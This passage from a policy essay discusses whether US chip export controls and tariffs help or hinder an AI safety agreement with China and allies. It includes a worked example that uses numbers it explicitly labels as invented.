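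80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, though the best Chinese models are only about six months behind. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose bargaining with this kind of advantage. They think China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a deal that binds both countries.

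Unlike present policy, their proposal aims for an agreement. If chip controls are to enforce a treaty, Beijing needs to know what it must do to have them relaxed. When the Commerce Department tightened the controls in November, it did not tie any relaxation to safety. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to the idea of governing AI through hardware, and observes that China gradually became their main target. Washington built the policy to keep China behind, so Chinese officials would find it hard to accept it as neutral enforcement.

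China can also retaliate. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that American economic pressure on China has lacked the conditions for success because each country depends on the other. Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell all earned more in China than in the United States, and Beijing has used export controls too. In Drezner's terms, the two countries are adversaries that expect many conflicts, so even a costly threat should win only moderate concessions, which counts against relying on threats alone.

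Washington may need a deal less than Goldstein and Salib suppose. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 or 14 months behind, about twice the present gap, if they could not follow closely behind American ones. An American slowdown would therefore slow them somewhat too. The article concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own companies without giving up the lead. Such regulation would not bind any other country, but it might persuade Beijing that Washington was serious.

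Export controls already give the American government a legal tool that could help it keep its own promises under an agreement, as well as punish other countries. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle for AI Model Supremacy*, describes a de facto licensing system in which officials use export controls to decide which American models the public may use. It is less clear who would run such a system. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* finds that no single American institution is clearly in charge of testing models, deciding on their release or negotiating about their risks.

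### Allies without Washington

Coercion might push allies to act together. Hopewell suggests a trade pact similar to a mutual defence pact, in which members would jointly retaliate against any country that used economic coercion. She has both China and the United States in mind. The EU adopted its own law for such retaliation in 2023. A government that belonged to a wider pact could write a safety law with less fear of facing American tariffs alone.

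Hopewell's proposal concerns trade rules, and nobody has built an AI agreement on it. The nearest equivalent is Britain's plan to work with "middle powers" on AI security, which does not promise joint retaliation. Allied governments have some leverage, since most leading American developers signed the EU's code to keep easier access to a large market. A group that included the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea could require the same tests before a model went on sale in any of their markets.

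Such a pact could be binding and useful without covering the worst risks. Its members could keep a dangerous model out of their markets but could not stop an American or Chinese company from training it, using it internally or losing control of it. The pact would probably be most useful as a draft of an agreement that Washington could join later, as long as the allies had not designed it mainly as a defence against the United States.

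### A calculation with invented numbers

A rough formula shows why the harm from coercion could be real but hard to see. The odds of an agreement that includes the United States can be treated as the chance that Washington is willing, times the chance that enough allies are willing, times the chance that governments can verify and ratify the result. Suppose that coercion cuts the chance that enough allies are willing from 0.8 to 0.6, and that the chance of verification and ratification is 0.3. These numbers are invented for illustration and are not forecasts.

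| Chance that the US is willing | Odds without coercion | Odds with coercion | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 0.3 percentage points |
| 20% | 4.8% | 3.6% | 1.2 percentage points |
| 50% | 12% | 9% | 3 percentage points |

In every row, coercion cuts the odds of an agreement by a quarter. When Washington is almost certain to refuse, that drop is hard to notice because the odds are already very low. Once American willingness reaches 50 percent, the same loss of allied support lowers the odds by ten times as many percentage points. The harm would therefore show only when an American government wanted an agreement and some of the partners it needed were reluctant. We would expect no visible damage in 2025 and 2026 under either explanation, so its absence doesn't help us choose between them.

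Under the formula, if American willingness is 5 percent, it has to rise only to about 6.7 percent to fully offset the damage from coercion. If it is 50 percent, it has to rise to about 67 percent, which is a much larger political change. Someone who wants a treaty should therefore worry mostly about American attitudes while they are hostile, and more about allied trust as those attitudes improve.

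Multiplying the three figures is correct only if each is estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold, so the 0.6 has to apply to allies facing a United States that already wants a deal. Those allies might be more willing than they seem today, especially if a new president had dropped the tariffs. Coercion could also reduce the third figure by making allies refuse American inspectors. If that figure fell from 0.3 to 0.25 as well, the odds in the bottom row would drop from 12 percent to 7.5 percent.

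A serious accident could raise all three figures together, because frightened governments would forgive old disputes and legislatures would ratify faster. The formula leaves out China, although an agreement to limit training would probably need China's consent. It also treats every agreement as equally good, but distrustful allies might sign only a weak one.

The effect of the tariffs also depends on when an American government wants a treaty. If allied trust recovers as quickly as it seems to have done between Trump's first tariffs and the Bletchley summit, most of the damage could be gone by then. But if a dangerous incident changed minds in Washington in 2027, American officials would be asking for help from governments whose exporters had just begun to face the new tariffs.
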